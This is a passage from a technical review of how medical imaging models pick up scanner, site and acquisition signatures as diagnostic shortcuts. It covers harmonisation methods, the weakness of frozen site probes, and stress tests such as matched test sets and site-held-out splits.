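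The result for view is strong evidence that the ranking depends on it, but patients with AP images are usually sicker. Their findings may be easier to see, and AP patients without the finding may have other problems that resemble it. Both would widen the difference even for a model that ignored the view. The test would be more convincing among patients of similar severity, or on AP and PA images of the same person taken close together in time.

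### Limits of heatmaps

Heatmaps, such as the saliency maps in DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 study, can reveal a shortcut that occupies a small area, such as a metal letter. They are much less useful for noise, contrast and other signatures spread across the whole image.

Suppose that, in an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a difference in detector noise raises the log odds of disease by 3, spread evenly over all 50,176 pixels, and a letter covering 100 pixels raises them by 1. Each pixel in the letter contributes 0.01, while the noise contributes about 0.00006 per pixel. The letter would look more than 160 times brighter on a map of each pixel's contribution, although the noise has three times the effect.

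A map that highlights the lungs shows where the evidence is, but not whether the network responded to pneumonia or to the texture of the image there, because that part of the X-ray also contains the detector's grain and the effects of the manufacturer's processing.

The closest experimental evidence concerns race. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that saliency maps had marked as important for identifying race, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. Removing any one square of a 3 × 3 grid made little difference, and in most cases a single square was enough for almost the same performance as the whole image. A scanner signature could be spread just as widely across the image, since many cells were decisive in the hospital classifier of Zech and colleagues.

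Importance scores have a related problem when researchers give a model the scanner's identity as an input. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) did this with data from ABCD, a US study of children's development, and scanner identity scored highest among the non-image variables. The paper warns that the ranking may partly reflect how many data columns scanner identity used, and that the score can't separate the effects of the machine from those of the people scanned on it.

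### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | What a positive result shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on fixed features (Souza and colleagues) | Embeddings and site labels | The features contain the site | Untrained networks can pass too |
| Comparing diagnostic scores and directions (Glocker and colleagues) | Features, scores and similar patients in each group | The diagnosis shifts between groups | Unrecorded differences in illness or labelling |
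| Varying the encoding (Brown and colleagues) | Training data and many training runs | Error gaps depend on the encoded attribute | The range of encoding may be too narrow |
| Removing the attribute (Kim and colleagues) | Embeddings and a retrained classifier | Diagnosis benefits from the attribute or its correlates | The classifier can compensate; real disease signs may go too |
| Mediation analysis (Souza and colleagues) | True and predicted diagnoses, and the site | Predictions are associated with the site beyond the true diagnosis | A site guessed from the same features may reflect disease |
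| Varying the link between site and diagnosis (Carretero and colleagues) | Sites with both diagnoses, and retraining | The training method picks up the shortcut when it pays | The artificial link may be stronger than the real one |
| Pairs with and against the association (*DDxBasis*) | Scores, diagnoses and recorded settings | Ranking depends on the setting | Groups may differ in severity |
| Heatmap | The model and individual images | A region affects the prediction | Misses signatures spread across the image |

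A hospital that buys a finished product often has no access to its embeddings or training data, but it can still compare the model's scores across scanners and views, or run the test of pairs. Developers can also retrain the model on data with a weaker link between site and diagnosis. If the retrained model performs better on patients who don't fit the original association, the original model probably used the shortcut.

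## Removing the signature and checking that it is gone

Developers who find that a model relies on a hospital's signature in the images can also try to remove that signature, which is called *harmonisation*. The main methods differ in what they change.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| ComBat | Measurements from images, the site of each person, and variables to protect, such as age | The same measurements with each site's average and spread adjusted |
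| Image translation | An image and a target site | A new image meant to look as if the target site made it |
| Adversarial unlearning | Training images with labels for the task and the site | A network whose features reveal less about the site |
| Projection | Embeddings from a fixed network, with site labels | Embeddings without the directions that a linear site classifier uses |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | Images of the same tissue from several scanners | An updated network that gives those images similar embeddings |

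### ComBat

ComBat comes from genetics, where laboratories process samples in batches that differ slightly. It assumes that each measurement, such as the volume of a brain region, is a sum of several parts:

Y = α + βk + γ + δε

Here α is the overall average, k stands for the variables to protect (usually age and sex), β is their effect, γ is the site's shift, and ε is what remains of the person's individual difference, which the site stretches or shrinks by δ. ComBat estimates these numbers, removes the site's part and puts the rest back:

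harmonised Y = (Y − α − βk − γ)/δ + α + βk

Suppose the model predicts a hippocampus of 3,500 mm³ for someone's age and sex, and the site adds 200 mm³ and multiplies individual differences by 1.25. A measurement of 3,950 mm³ then becomes (3,950 − 3,500 − 200)/1.25 + 3,500 = 3,700 mm³.

ComBat assumes that a site's effects on different measurements come from a common distribution, which makes its estimates for small sites more stable. It still needs a representative sample from every site, so *Neuroharmony* describes it as unsuitable for a single scan from a new scanner.

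Wachinger and colleagues tested whether a random forest could identify the source study from brain volumes harmonised with ComBat. They harmonised the volumes of healthy people in a collection of 17 brain MRI studies by imaging site, then trained the classifier on the results.

| Processing | Study identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Each site rescaled to the same average and spread | 43% |
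| Site shift removed by linear regression | 54% |
| ComBat, nothing protected | 42% |
| ComBat, age and sex protected | 50% |
| ComBat, age and sex protected, other sources of variation also removed | 45% |
| Age and sex alone, no brain measurements | 37.9% |

Simple rescaling and ComBat with nothing protected gave the lowest scores, but they also removed nearly all of the correlation between age and the size of the ventricles and hippocampus. Protecting age and sex kept the correlation but made the studies easier to identify, as expected, because they recruited people of different ages. The last version of ComBat also removed the effects of manufacturer, field strength and a principal component that captures variation shared by all the measurements. It strengthened the correlations with age to 0.62 for the ventricles and −0.38 for the hippocampus.

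After ComBat, a classifier could still identify the study more often than it could from age and sex alone. Unrecorded differences between participants may explain part of the gap. ComBat also adjusts measurements one at a time, so two sites can have the same average and spread for every region and still differ in how the regions vary together.

Harmonisation also significantly reduced the error in predicting age in a study left out of training (P = 0.0064 for ComBat against the raw measurements). This gain may be partly circular, because if the researchers protected age in this experiment, ComBat needed the ages of people in the test study to estimate that study's site shifts.

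### When the site and the disease are associated

Suppose a disease shrinks the hippocampus by 400 mm³, and two hospitals with identical scanners each scan 100 people. At hospital A 75 of them have the disease, and at hospital B 25 do, so the hospitals' averages differ by 200 mm³ because of the disease. If ComBat isn't given the diagnoses, it treats this difference as a scanner effect. It raises every measurement from A by 100 mm³ and lowers every one from B by the same amount. On average the patients' measurements rise by 50 mm³ and the healthy people's fall by 50 mm³, so the difference between the groups shrinks from 400 to 300 mm³. If all the patients were at A and all the healthy people at B, it would shrink to zero.

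The other methods face the same danger whenever they rely on site labels, because sites differ in their patients as well as their scanners. Researchers can add the diagnosis to ComBat's protected variables, but this works only if some sites have both patients and healthy people. It also requires a diagnosis for everyone, which a hospital doesn't have for the new patients it wants to diagnose. Protection can also distort results. *Spatially-informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction* (2026) suggests that harmonisation can slightly amplify signals correlated with the protected variables.

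### Translating images to a target site

ComBat usually works on measurements, but many neural networks take whole images as input. Liu and Yap (2024), in *Learning multi-site harmonization of magnetic resonance images without traveling human phantoms*, trained a network to separate a scan's anatomy from the appearance its site gives it. The network then combines the anatomy with the appearance of any other site to generate a new scan. The study used more than 6,000 brain scans and didn't need scans of the same people at several sites.

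Errors in a generated image can be hard to detect because researchers rarely have a real scan of the same person from the target site to compare it with. They often use a site classifier instead. *Contrastive Anatomy-Contrast Disentanglement* (2025) translates scans from three London hospitals to the style of one of them, then checks that the classifier assigns the results to the target scanner rather than the original.

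Removing anatomy from an image could also remove its site signature, so low accuracy in identifying the site is not enough to show that harmonization worked. In *Unified Multi-Site Multi-Sequence Brain MRI Harmonization Enriched by Biomedical Semantic Style* (2026), a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, reduced the balanced accuracy of identifying the site among 58 sites to 16.6%, but age predictions from its images were worse than those from images produced by the paper's own method.

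Avci and colleagues measured site classification and age prediction on the ON-Harmony scans, which show the same people at several sites. One version of their translation model, DIST-CLIP, lowered the site classifier's accuracy from 0.79 to 0.42 and barely changed the average error in predicted age (8.80 to 8.89 years). HACA3, an existing translation model, left the classifier's accuracy at 0.78 and raised the age error to 9.13 years.

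### Unlearning the scanner during training

Instead of changing the images, Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, changed what the network learns from them. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Train the network on its main task, such as predicting age from a brain scan.
2. Keep its features fixed and train a classifier to identify the scanner from them.
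3. Keep the classifier fixed and change the features so that it gives every scanner the same probability.

The third step minimises a *confusion loss*:

L = −(1/S) Σₛ Σₖ (1/N) log pₛₖ

where S is the number of scans, N the number of scanners, and pₛₖ the probability that the classifier gives scanner k for scan s. With three scanners, the loss for one scan is 1.10 if each gets a probability of one third, and 3.08 if the classifier gives one scanner 98% and the others 1% each. *ImUnity* (2021) builds the same step into an image-translation model.

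Dinsdale and colleagues trained networks to predict age using scans from UK Biobank, OASIS and Whitehall II, three collections made on different Siemens scanners. A classifier could identify the scanner from an ordinary network's features 98% of the time. After unlearning, it was right 34% of the time, and guessing would be right 33% of the time. They kept training this classifier on the final features until it stopped improving, which makes the result more convincing than a test with a classifier trained only on earlier features. A new classifier of another type might still have detected scanner information.

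Unlearning did not make age prediction worse. The average errors in the three collections were 3.38, 3.90 and 2.56 years, compared with 3.55, 3.90 and 2.62 without it. The benefit for a new scanner was less consistent. When networks were trained on two collections and tested on the third, unlearning reduced the error from 4.56 to 3.38 years on UK Biobank but only from 4.19 to 4.07 on OASIS, and increased it slightly on Whitehall II, from 4.56 to 4.60.

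The three collections had broadly similar age distributions, so the networks could remove information about the scanner without losing much information about age. For collections that differ more, Dinsdale and colleagues propose training the main task on everyone but unlearning the scanner only on people in the overlapping age range. If one scanner had most of the patients, the same approach would use only the healthy participants for unlearning.

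### Projecting out the site directions

A hospital that uses a finished foundation model can't retrain it this way, but it can edit the embeddings. A linear site classifier multiplies an embedding z by a list of weights w. *Iterative null-space projection* (INLP) removes the part of the embedding that lies along w:

z′ = z − [(w·z)/(w·w)] w

Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to predict the site from image embeddings, removes the component of each embedding that lies along the classifier's weights, then trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats the process. If the weights are (0, 1), the embeddings (0.4, 5) and (0.4, 1) both become (0.4, 0). But if one hospital also has sicker patients, the classifier will put some weight on signs of illness, and the projection will remove part of those too.

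Rahbar applied INLP and ComBat to the frozen brain MRI models. The site score at the last stage of the brain-pretrained model fell from 0.94 to 0.066 with INLP and to 0.000 with ComBat, where 0 is chance level. Removal did not hurt prediction of a single label for each person at sites left out of training. For sex, balanced accuracy was 0.580 without removal, 0.626 with INLP and 0.616 with ComBat. For autism diagnosis, which was associated with site, ComBat did better because it protected the diagnosis. Neither method gave a significant improvement.

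Removal did much more damage to *segmentation*, outlining structures in the image. Rahbar attached a decoder to the frozen model and trained it on scans from two sites. At new sites, its Dice score, which measures overlap between predicted and reference outlines, was 0.84, so the decoder already worked well despite the site signature. Removing the site directions at the last stage changed almost nothing. Removing them at all five stages lowered the score to 0.18, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 0.83. The score for the hippocampus fell from 0.832 to 0.004, and for the brain's white matter from 0.892 to 0.788.

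Rahbar concludes that the directions that encode the site also encode anatomy. The random control supports this, but Rahbar removed the directions after the decoder had learned to use the complete features, so retraining it on the edited features might recover some of the lost performance. The reference outlines also came from SynthSeg, a program designed to cope with scanner differences, rather than from people.

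Site removal can fail even when the features hold plenty of useful information. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI Foundation Models*, tested eight sets of frozen features on 17 public datasets. They trained a classifier on all but one dataset to identify the type of MRI scan, such as T1-weighted or FLAIR, and tested it on the one left out. They compared INLP, adversarial training, LEACE (which removes, in a single step, the linear directions that predict the dataset) and CORAL (which gives every dataset's features the same average and covariance). None of the 32 combinations of method and features improved the result significantly, and seven made it significantly worse.

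This seems to happen because the difference between two types of scan points in a different direction in each dataset's embeddings. The directions that identify the dataset then include those that separate the scan types. Within the training datasets, LEACE lowered the balanced accuracy for scan type by 0.14 to 0.24 in the seven neural networks, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 0.01 to 0.05.

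In sex prediction, part of the problem was a constant shift in each dataset, which alignment can correct. With basic image statistics as features, CORAL alignment raised balanced accuracy from 0.51 to 0.65, while aligning to the wrong dataset gave 0.52. Harmonisation can therefore help when sites differ by a constant shift. Luu and Tuchinov suggest first testing for this shift by subtracting each dataset's average.

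### Contrastive fine-tuning on matched slides

Pathologists can scan one slide on several machines and use the matching images to show a network what should stay the same. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* does this with a method called SPECTRA, which uses a public dataset covering 46 types of tissue, 13 staining recipes and seven slide scanners. Software has aligned 16,278 small regions in the dataset across all 91 combinations of stain and scanner.

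Each training step takes 900 regions under two combinations, a and b. For region i under combination a, the network should find the same region among all 900 under combination b. The basic penalty is

L = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the embedding of region i under a and region j under b, and τ is 0.07. Because all 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, recognising either one can't help to find the match. The full method also changes the weight of regions with similar tissue. It trains only small add-on modules with less than 5% as many parameters as the original network.

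Of the seven foundation models tested, those with the lowest PathoROB robustness index gained the most from SPECTRA. Phikon-v2's index, for example, rose from 0.470 to 0.836. For scanners left out of training, the share of regions matched correctly among 256 candidates rose from 75–98% to more than 99%, although the tissue regions were the same as in training. The average AUC on 38 slide-classification tasks from another collection rose by between 0.009 and 0.038.

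The gains on PathoROB are somewhat optimistic because the researchers also used it to decide when to stop training. On one test built from TCGA, where the hospital often indicates the cancer type, performance fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The models may have stopped using the hospital as a shortcut, or they may have lost real information about the tissue, and the experiments don't show which. The slides with different stains come from neighbouring slices of tissue, so the method may also teach a network to ignore small biological differences between slices. As the earlier results for Virchow2 showed, a signature can remain even when the robustness index is high.

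### The October 2026 audit of site probes

Many researchers judge harmonisation with a *frozen probe*, a site classifier trained on the original images and applied unchanged to the processed ones. If its accuracy falls, they conclude that the processing has removed the site signature. Islam, Martínez and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion in *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score*, using 1,112 T1-weighted brain scans from the 17 sites of ABIDE I. They took one horizontal slice from each scan and tried to make it look as if it came from New York University (NYU), the largest site. The test set contained 90 people from the other 16 sites.

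They compared ten sets of outputs from seven methods. The methods were a form of ComBat that adjusts each pixel, histogram matching, and five kinds of image translation, three of which they ran in two versions. They trained five ResNet-18 probes with the frozen probe's short recipe, each with a different random seed, then trained five more for four times as long, until their accuracy was stable. The table gives balanced accuracy, which would be 0.06 for guessing.

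| Images tested | Frozen probe | Same recipe, five seeds | Longer training, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.81–0.98 | 1.00 |
| ComBat on pixels | 0.27 | 0.26–0.37 | 0.28–0.42 |
| Histogram matching | 0.44 | 0.27–0.59 | 0.55–0.68 |
| CycleGAN | 0.31 | 0.13–0.59 | 0.44–0.54 |
| StarGAN, aggressive | 0.21 | 0.18–0.54 | 0.65–0.81 |
| StarGAN, conservative | 0.83 | 0.66–0.89 | 0.94–0.99 |
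| DLEST-style, 1,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.96–1.00 |
| DLEST-style, 1,500 steps | 0.67 | 0.65–0.82 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Diffusion, first sample | 0.37 | 0.24–0.63 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Diffusion, second sample | 0.35 | 0.30–0.62 | 0.50–0.59 |
| HACA3 | 0.25 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.23–0.33 |
| Gaussian blur (control) | 0.07 | – | – |

The same CycleGAN images could score 0.13, which looks like near-complete removal, or 0.59, depending on the probe's random seed. High accuracy on the original scans did not guarantee a reliable check, since one probe scored 0.98 on those scans but only 0.20 on CycleGAN's outputs. Training the probes for longer narrowed the range and usually raised the score. For aggressive StarGAN, the score rose from 0.21, which had looked like successful removal, to at least 0.65.

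The blur reduced the frozen probe's accuracy to chance without harmonising the images. It moved their brightness values further from those of NYU, the target site, and the probe assigned almost every blurred image to Yale. Checking whether the probe's errors assign images to the target site would therefore flag the blur but not HACA3, because most of the frozen probe's errors on HACA3's outputs assigned them to NYU.

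Islam and colleagues then trained new probes on the processed images. On the HACA3 outputs, a new probe scored 0.75, compared with 0.25 for the frozen probe. A probe that used only the distribution of brightness values in each HACA3 image scored 0.71. On the outputs of histogram matching, CycleGAN and diffusion, probes trained on the outputs scored 0.87 to 0.91, compared with 0.33 to 0.45 for probes trained on original slices.

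### Why a failed classifier is weak evidence of removal

A classifier learns rules that work on its training images. Suppose that scans from site A are brighter than those from site B, and the classifier assigns every bright image to A. Inverting all the images would make it get every answer wrong. Inversion is reversible, so no information is lost, and a new classifier trained on the negatives would learn the opposite rule and do as well as before. A classifier trained on the original images may fail on harmonised ones in a similar way, because they look unlike its training data.

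The earlier bound on the total variation distance between two hospitals' images leads to the same conclusion. A good site classifier proves that the images differ, but they may still differ greatly when a classifier does poorly, because its accuracy sets only a minimum for the distance. Even when a newly trained classifier fails, this shows only that this kind of classifier could not find a difference with this much data.

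A new classifier's success doesn't prove that harmonisation failed, either. Probes given only the outline of the head scored 0.73 to 0.86, while age, sex and diagnosis together gave 0.22. Head outlines can differ because of the people scanned or how each site positioned them and framed the scan, and a method that preserves anatomy should leave much of this alone. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on the brain alone. For HACA3, a new probe trained on the images did no better than one given only the shape of the brain, but one trained on brightness distributions still scored 0.48, against 0.10 for the version trained on the original images. Some of the remaining signature was therefore in the brightness, which harmonisation is supposed to correct. These scores don't show whether a diagnostic model would use it.

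Islam and colleagues recommend that researchers report four things:

1. Results from several well-trained probes, with the training recipe, their accuracy on the original images, a baseline trained on shuffled labels, and how similar the outputs are to the inputs.
2. Results from probes trained on the harmonised images, with controls for head shape and brightness.
3. How close the images have moved to the target site, separately from how much they have changed.
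4. The uncertainty from the choice of test subjects and, for methods that generate images at random, from repeated samples.

The third item matters because a method can score well on similarity to the input by barely changing the image. The DLEST-style model trained for 1,000 steps kept its images closest to the originals, but it moved their brightness only a quarter as far towards NYU's as CycleGAN did. The two diffusion samples illustrate the fourth item, since they typically differed more from each other than from the input.

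The audit covers one collection, one target site and one slice per person, with only 2 to 15 test subjects from each site. The researchers built every method except HACA3 themselves, without tuning them, so the table does not rank the methods fairly. They also fitted ComBat on the test subjects. These limits matter less for the main conclusion, because one counterexample is enough to show that a frozen probe can fail while the site remains easy to identify. It is still unknown how often this happens with carefully tuned methods, whole scans and other parts of the body.

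## Designing stress tests around acquisition differences

A site probe can miss a signature that is still in the images, so developers also need to test whether the diagnosis itself gets worse when the equipment or settings change. A *stress test* is an evaluation built to expose one suspected weakness, beyond average accuracy on ordinary test images. For acquisition differences, the work can go in this order:

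1. List every acquisition variable on record for the images, such as view, device, department and software version.
2. Train classifiers to predict each variable from the pixels.
3. Measure how strongly each variable is associated with the diagnosis.
4. For each variable that is both readable and associated with the diagnosis, build a test that breaks the association or changes only that variable.
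5. Fix the model's decision threshold and the pass criterion before running the test.
6. Repeat the test on several training runs of the same model.
7. After deployment, watch for images unlike those in the test.

### Choosing the variables

Almost every recorded variable can be associated with the diagnosis. Of the 19 patient and hospital variables that Badgeley and colleagues recorded for their hip X-rays, 15 were significantly associated with fracture, and the other four were associated with it on at least one device. The hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding image features did not improve the prediction (P = 0.97). Selecting variables by statistical significance would therefore keep nearly all of them, so developers need to measure how large each association is.

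Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, turned steps 2 and 3 into two scores. Three of the researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, but the method is a research proposal and not a regulatory requirement. The *utility* of a variable A for a diagnosis Y is their mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty remaining once A is known. The researchers rescale the difference between them so that 1 means A determines the diagnosis, and they correct it for chance. *Detectability* is the same quantity calculated between the true value of A and a network's prediction of it from the image. If the disease changes the image, they train that network separately on diseased and healthy cases so that it can't use signs of disease to guess A.

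They applied the method to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions from the public ISIC 2019 collection, with malignant or benign as the diagnosis.

| Variable | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
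| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions were the easiest attributes to detect and the most strongly related to the diagnosis, probably because they identify the camera or the clinic. Even after the researchers resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels, a network could work out the original height. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but unrelated to the diagnosis in this collection.

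If malignant and benign lesions were equally common, a utility of 0.05 would correspond to a two-valued marker that matched the diagnosis 63% of the time. To test how much harm such a marker could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial one to the images. They trained networks on images in which the marker matched the diagnosis to varying degrees, then tested them on images in which it always indicated the wrong diagnosis. At the utility they had measured for the year and the image dimensions, the AUC dropped by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the marker was perfectly visible and associations seldom reverse completely between real hospitals, but it is a good reason not to dismiss a weak association. An earlier version of the screen, *Data AUDIT* (2023), also detected artefacts that were nearly imperceptible.

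The two scores only help identify which variables to examine. A variable can score highly on both because it is a real sign of disease, so a doctor has to decide which variables are legitimate. Variables that are readable from the image but unrelated to the diagnosis are also worth a quick check, because a new scanner can shift a model's output scores even if the model never learned to associate scanners with disease.

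According to *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, most imaging datasets don't contain the information needed to evaluate subgroups. Jain and colleagues developed a partial substitute for this information. They converted images into embeddings with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, and trained a linear classifier for each label to predict which validation images the original model got wrong. If the mistakes have something in common, the classifier predicts errors on new images better than chance.

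One test of the method used photographs of faces and a model trained to judge age on a collection in which most old faces were men and most young faces were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the photographs but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. The method probably works less well for detector grain or compression, which captions rarely mention. Someone also has to look at the flagged images and work out what they share.

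### Matched test sets

Badgeley and colleagues tested whether their hip-fracture model relied on the patient and hospital variables by changing the test set without changing the model. They kept all 207 test images with a fracture and chose a similar number without one whose recorded variables most closely matched those of the fracture cases. In a set like this, the scanner or the patient's age is of little use for predicting who has a fracture.

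The researchers measured similarity with Gower's method, which converts the difference on each variable to a number between 0 and 1 and averages the results. For example, if two patients are 80 and 70 years old in a group whose ages span 80 years, have the same sex, and were X-rayed on different scanners, the three differences are 0.125, 0 and 1, and their average, 0.375, is the dissimilarity. For each fracture image in turn, the researchers selected the most similar remaining image without a fracture.

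| Test set | Images | Patients | Scanners | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 5,970 | 2,256 | 11 | 0.78 |
| Random images without fractures | 416 | 275 | 10 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 252 | 9 | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 416 | 217 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 411 | 186 | 6 | 0.52 |

Shrinking the test set or matching it on age and sex made no difference to the AUC. The AUC fell significantly when the researchers also matched body mass index, pain and recent falls (P = 0.003), and it was no better than guessing when they added the hospital variables (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58). They concluded that the model had been predicting fractures through the associated variables instead of detecting the fractures themselves.

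It is harder to say how much of the drop is due to the patients and how much to the hospital. Matching on symptoms also evened out the odds of fracture on the two most common devices, presumably because staff send patients with different symptoms to different rooms. Some of the first drop, from 0.76 to 0.67, may therefore have come from the scanner. Matching on the hospital variables first might have attributed different shares of the drop to patients and hospital.

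The set of 411 images is large enough to support the main conclusion. The images came from only 186 patients, and two X-rays of the same hip are not independent, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow. Counting all of a patient's images as one observation would make it about 1.5 times as wide and raise its upper end to 0.61, still far below 0.78. The test's limited range is a more serious problem. Five of the 11 scanners dropped out, so the result doesn't apply to them. More than 5,500 images without fractures also went unused, and the later fracture cases were matched to whatever controls were left. Repeating the matching with the cases in a different order would show how much the AUC depends on the order.

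The model was also weak, so its failure is poor evidence about hip-fracture models in general. It was a logistic regression on ten numbers from a network trained on photographs, and the X-rays had been reduced to 299 × 299 pixels, which could easily erase a thin fracture line.

Badgeley and colleagues then ran the same test on the predictions of a much stronger model, which Gale and colleagues had built from emergency X-rays in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 on both a random test set and the fully matched one (P = 0.14). Gale's team had about twice as many training images, a fracture rate of 12% instead of 3%, and labels that people had partly checked. They also trained a network to find the hip joint and passed only that region to the fracture model at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, which removed the corners and much of the background. Any of these differences could explain the better result. The Adelaide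 records also contained fewer variables to match on, so the test was easier to pass than the New York test. Still, an AUC of 0.99 after matching makes it very unlikely that the model depended mainly on the variables in those records.

### Keeping each site on one side of the split

An ordinary random split puts slides from the same hospital in both the training and test sets, so a model that has learned to associate a hospital with a diagnosis scores higher on the test. Howard and colleagues prevented this in their study of tumour slides by assigning all slides from each site to one of three groups, then training on two groups and testing on the third.

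If they assigned sites at random, one group could end up with nearly all the positive cases. They therefore let an optimisation program choose the assignment that came closest to giving every group the same number of patients in each category. The quantity to minimise can be written as

Σ_f Σ_c (n_fc − N_c/k)²

where n_fc is the number of patients of category c in group f, N_c is the total in that category, and k is the number of groups. With two groups and four sites that have 40, 30, 20 and 10 positive patients, the program would pair 40 with 10 and 30 with 20. The balance was perfect for 32 of the 58 characteristics the researchers tried to predict. It was poor for seven, all in colorectal cancer, where only a few sites had contributed patients.

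Across the 58 characteristics, the AUC fell by an average of 0.069 compared with an ordinary split. Of the 56 that a network could predict with the ordinary split, 20 were no longer detectable.

| Prediction | Ordinary split | Whole sites held out |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK fusion, squamous cell lung cancer | 0.678 | 0.404 |
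| Three-year progression-free survival, squamous cell lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Models still did well at predicting characteristics that pathologists can see on a slide, including tumour grade and the difference between lobular and ductal breast cancer, as well as oestrogen-receptor status and several common mutations. Recolouring the slides helped only a little, since even the best method left 17.5% of the predictable characteristics undetectable.

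The University of Chicago was the only breast cancer site where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with the ordinary split wrongly assigned African ancestry to tissue from Chicago's patients of European ancestry more often than networks trained with whole sites held out. This would happen if the networks had learned the appearance of the hospital's images, although the sample included only three such patients.

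A lower score on held-out sites can have other causes. Some of the mutations were rare, so a few patients could change the AUC substantially, which may be why some scores fell below 0.5. Howard and colleagues also point out that the method can hide a true biological association if it occurs at only one site. The split also depends on correct site labels. Dehkharghanian and colleagues found Emory University listed under two names in the same collection, so a program that treated these as two hospitals could put Emory's images in both the training and test sets.

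### When the held-out hospital uses the same equipment

A hospital held out for testing may use the same equipment in the same way as the training hospitals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training hospitals use company A's machines at the bedside and company B's in the X-ray department, and that 70% of patients with pneumonia but only 30% of the others have images from company A. A model that relies only on the manufacturer has an AUC of 0.70, by the formula used earlier for a model that relies only on the hospital. If the held-out hospital uses the two companies' machines in the same way, the model scores 0.70 there too, and the external test appears to confirm that it works. At a hospital where the machines' roles and these percentages are reversed, the same model scores 0.30.

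A table of manufacturer against hospital, with the disease rate in each cell, would reveal this problem before anyone trains a model. If enough cells are filled, developers can leave out one manufacturer at a time as well as one hospital at a time. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes a similar split, which held out two of seven scanners and three of 13 stains. This left 50 combinations for training and 41 for testing, and every test combination included at least one unfamiliar scanner or stain. If one hospital owns all of a manufacturer's machines, no split can separate that manufacturer from the hospital.

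Scanner models from the same manufacturer may add little variety to a stress test. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, researchers trained a small add-on network to give the same specimen similar embeddings across scanners, using various combinations of training scanners. The least successful combinations most often included both Leica models, while the best always included one Leica and the Hamamatsu. Agreement across all six test scanners improved by 27% with three training scanners and stopped improving at five. These results concern training, but similar scanners probably add little to a test set too.

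The range of settings can be just as narrow within one programme. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* evaluated three software products on images from one Canon and one Fujifilm detector, all taken at 120 kVp with the same type of grid. This test suits a screening programme with the same setup, but it provides no evidence about bedside images, which hospitals often take at a lower voltage and sometimes without a grid.

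### Results for each view and device

The easiest test is to report results separately for each view, device and type of unit, because a pooled score can hide poor performance in some groups. For example, 60.5% of the chest X-rays that Kim and colleagues used were portable AP images, so a model could do badly on the rest and still score well overall.

Bannur, Oktay and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Analysis of Visual COVID-19 Features from Chest Radiographs*, trained a network to flag chest X-rays that a radiologist would consider suggestive of COVID-19 and tested it on 400 images from hospitals in Birmingham, England. They then fitted a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the images by a recorded attribute to isolate the groups with the most mistakes. Of the attributes they considered, the view was most strongly associated with errors. The network was wrong on 22.3% of AP images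 and 14.8% of PA images.

The overall error rate is a poor summary of the network's mistakes because the two views had different mixes of patients, with typical COVID-19 much more common in AP images. If the PA images had had the same mix of normal, typical, indeterminate and other findings as the AP images, the network's error rate on them would have been about 22.9%, almost the same as for AP. Breaking down the published counts by type of mistake is more informative.

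| View | Suggestive images flagged | Other images correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 140 of 166 (84%) | 76 of 112 (68%) |
| PA | 19 of 33 (58%) | 85 of 89 (96%) |

The network flagged a larger share of AP images than PA images, whether or not the images were suggestive of COVID-19. A model that adds something to the score of every AP image would produce this pattern, but so could the more severe illness of patients who need AP images. Three clinicians also struggled with the PA images that had indeterminate findings, misjudging 52%, 81% and 95% of them. A table of results by view should therefore include sensitivity and specificity, and a gap between views in either is a reason to run a matched or paired test.

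Acquisition settings can also explain why a model performs differently across patient groups. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias, in which a model misses disease more often in underserved groups. A hospital that finds such a gap should check whether it remains among X-rays taken with the same view and device. If one group has more of its X-rays taken at the bedside, part of the gap may come from the equipment.

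### The same patient or slide on two devices

Scanning each specimen on two scanners removes the problem of matching, because the patient and the diagnosis are identical. It also requires fewer specimens. If a model's scores on the two scanners have a correlation of 0.9, a paired test needs about a twentieth as many specimens as a comparison of two separate groups to measure the average difference with the same precision.

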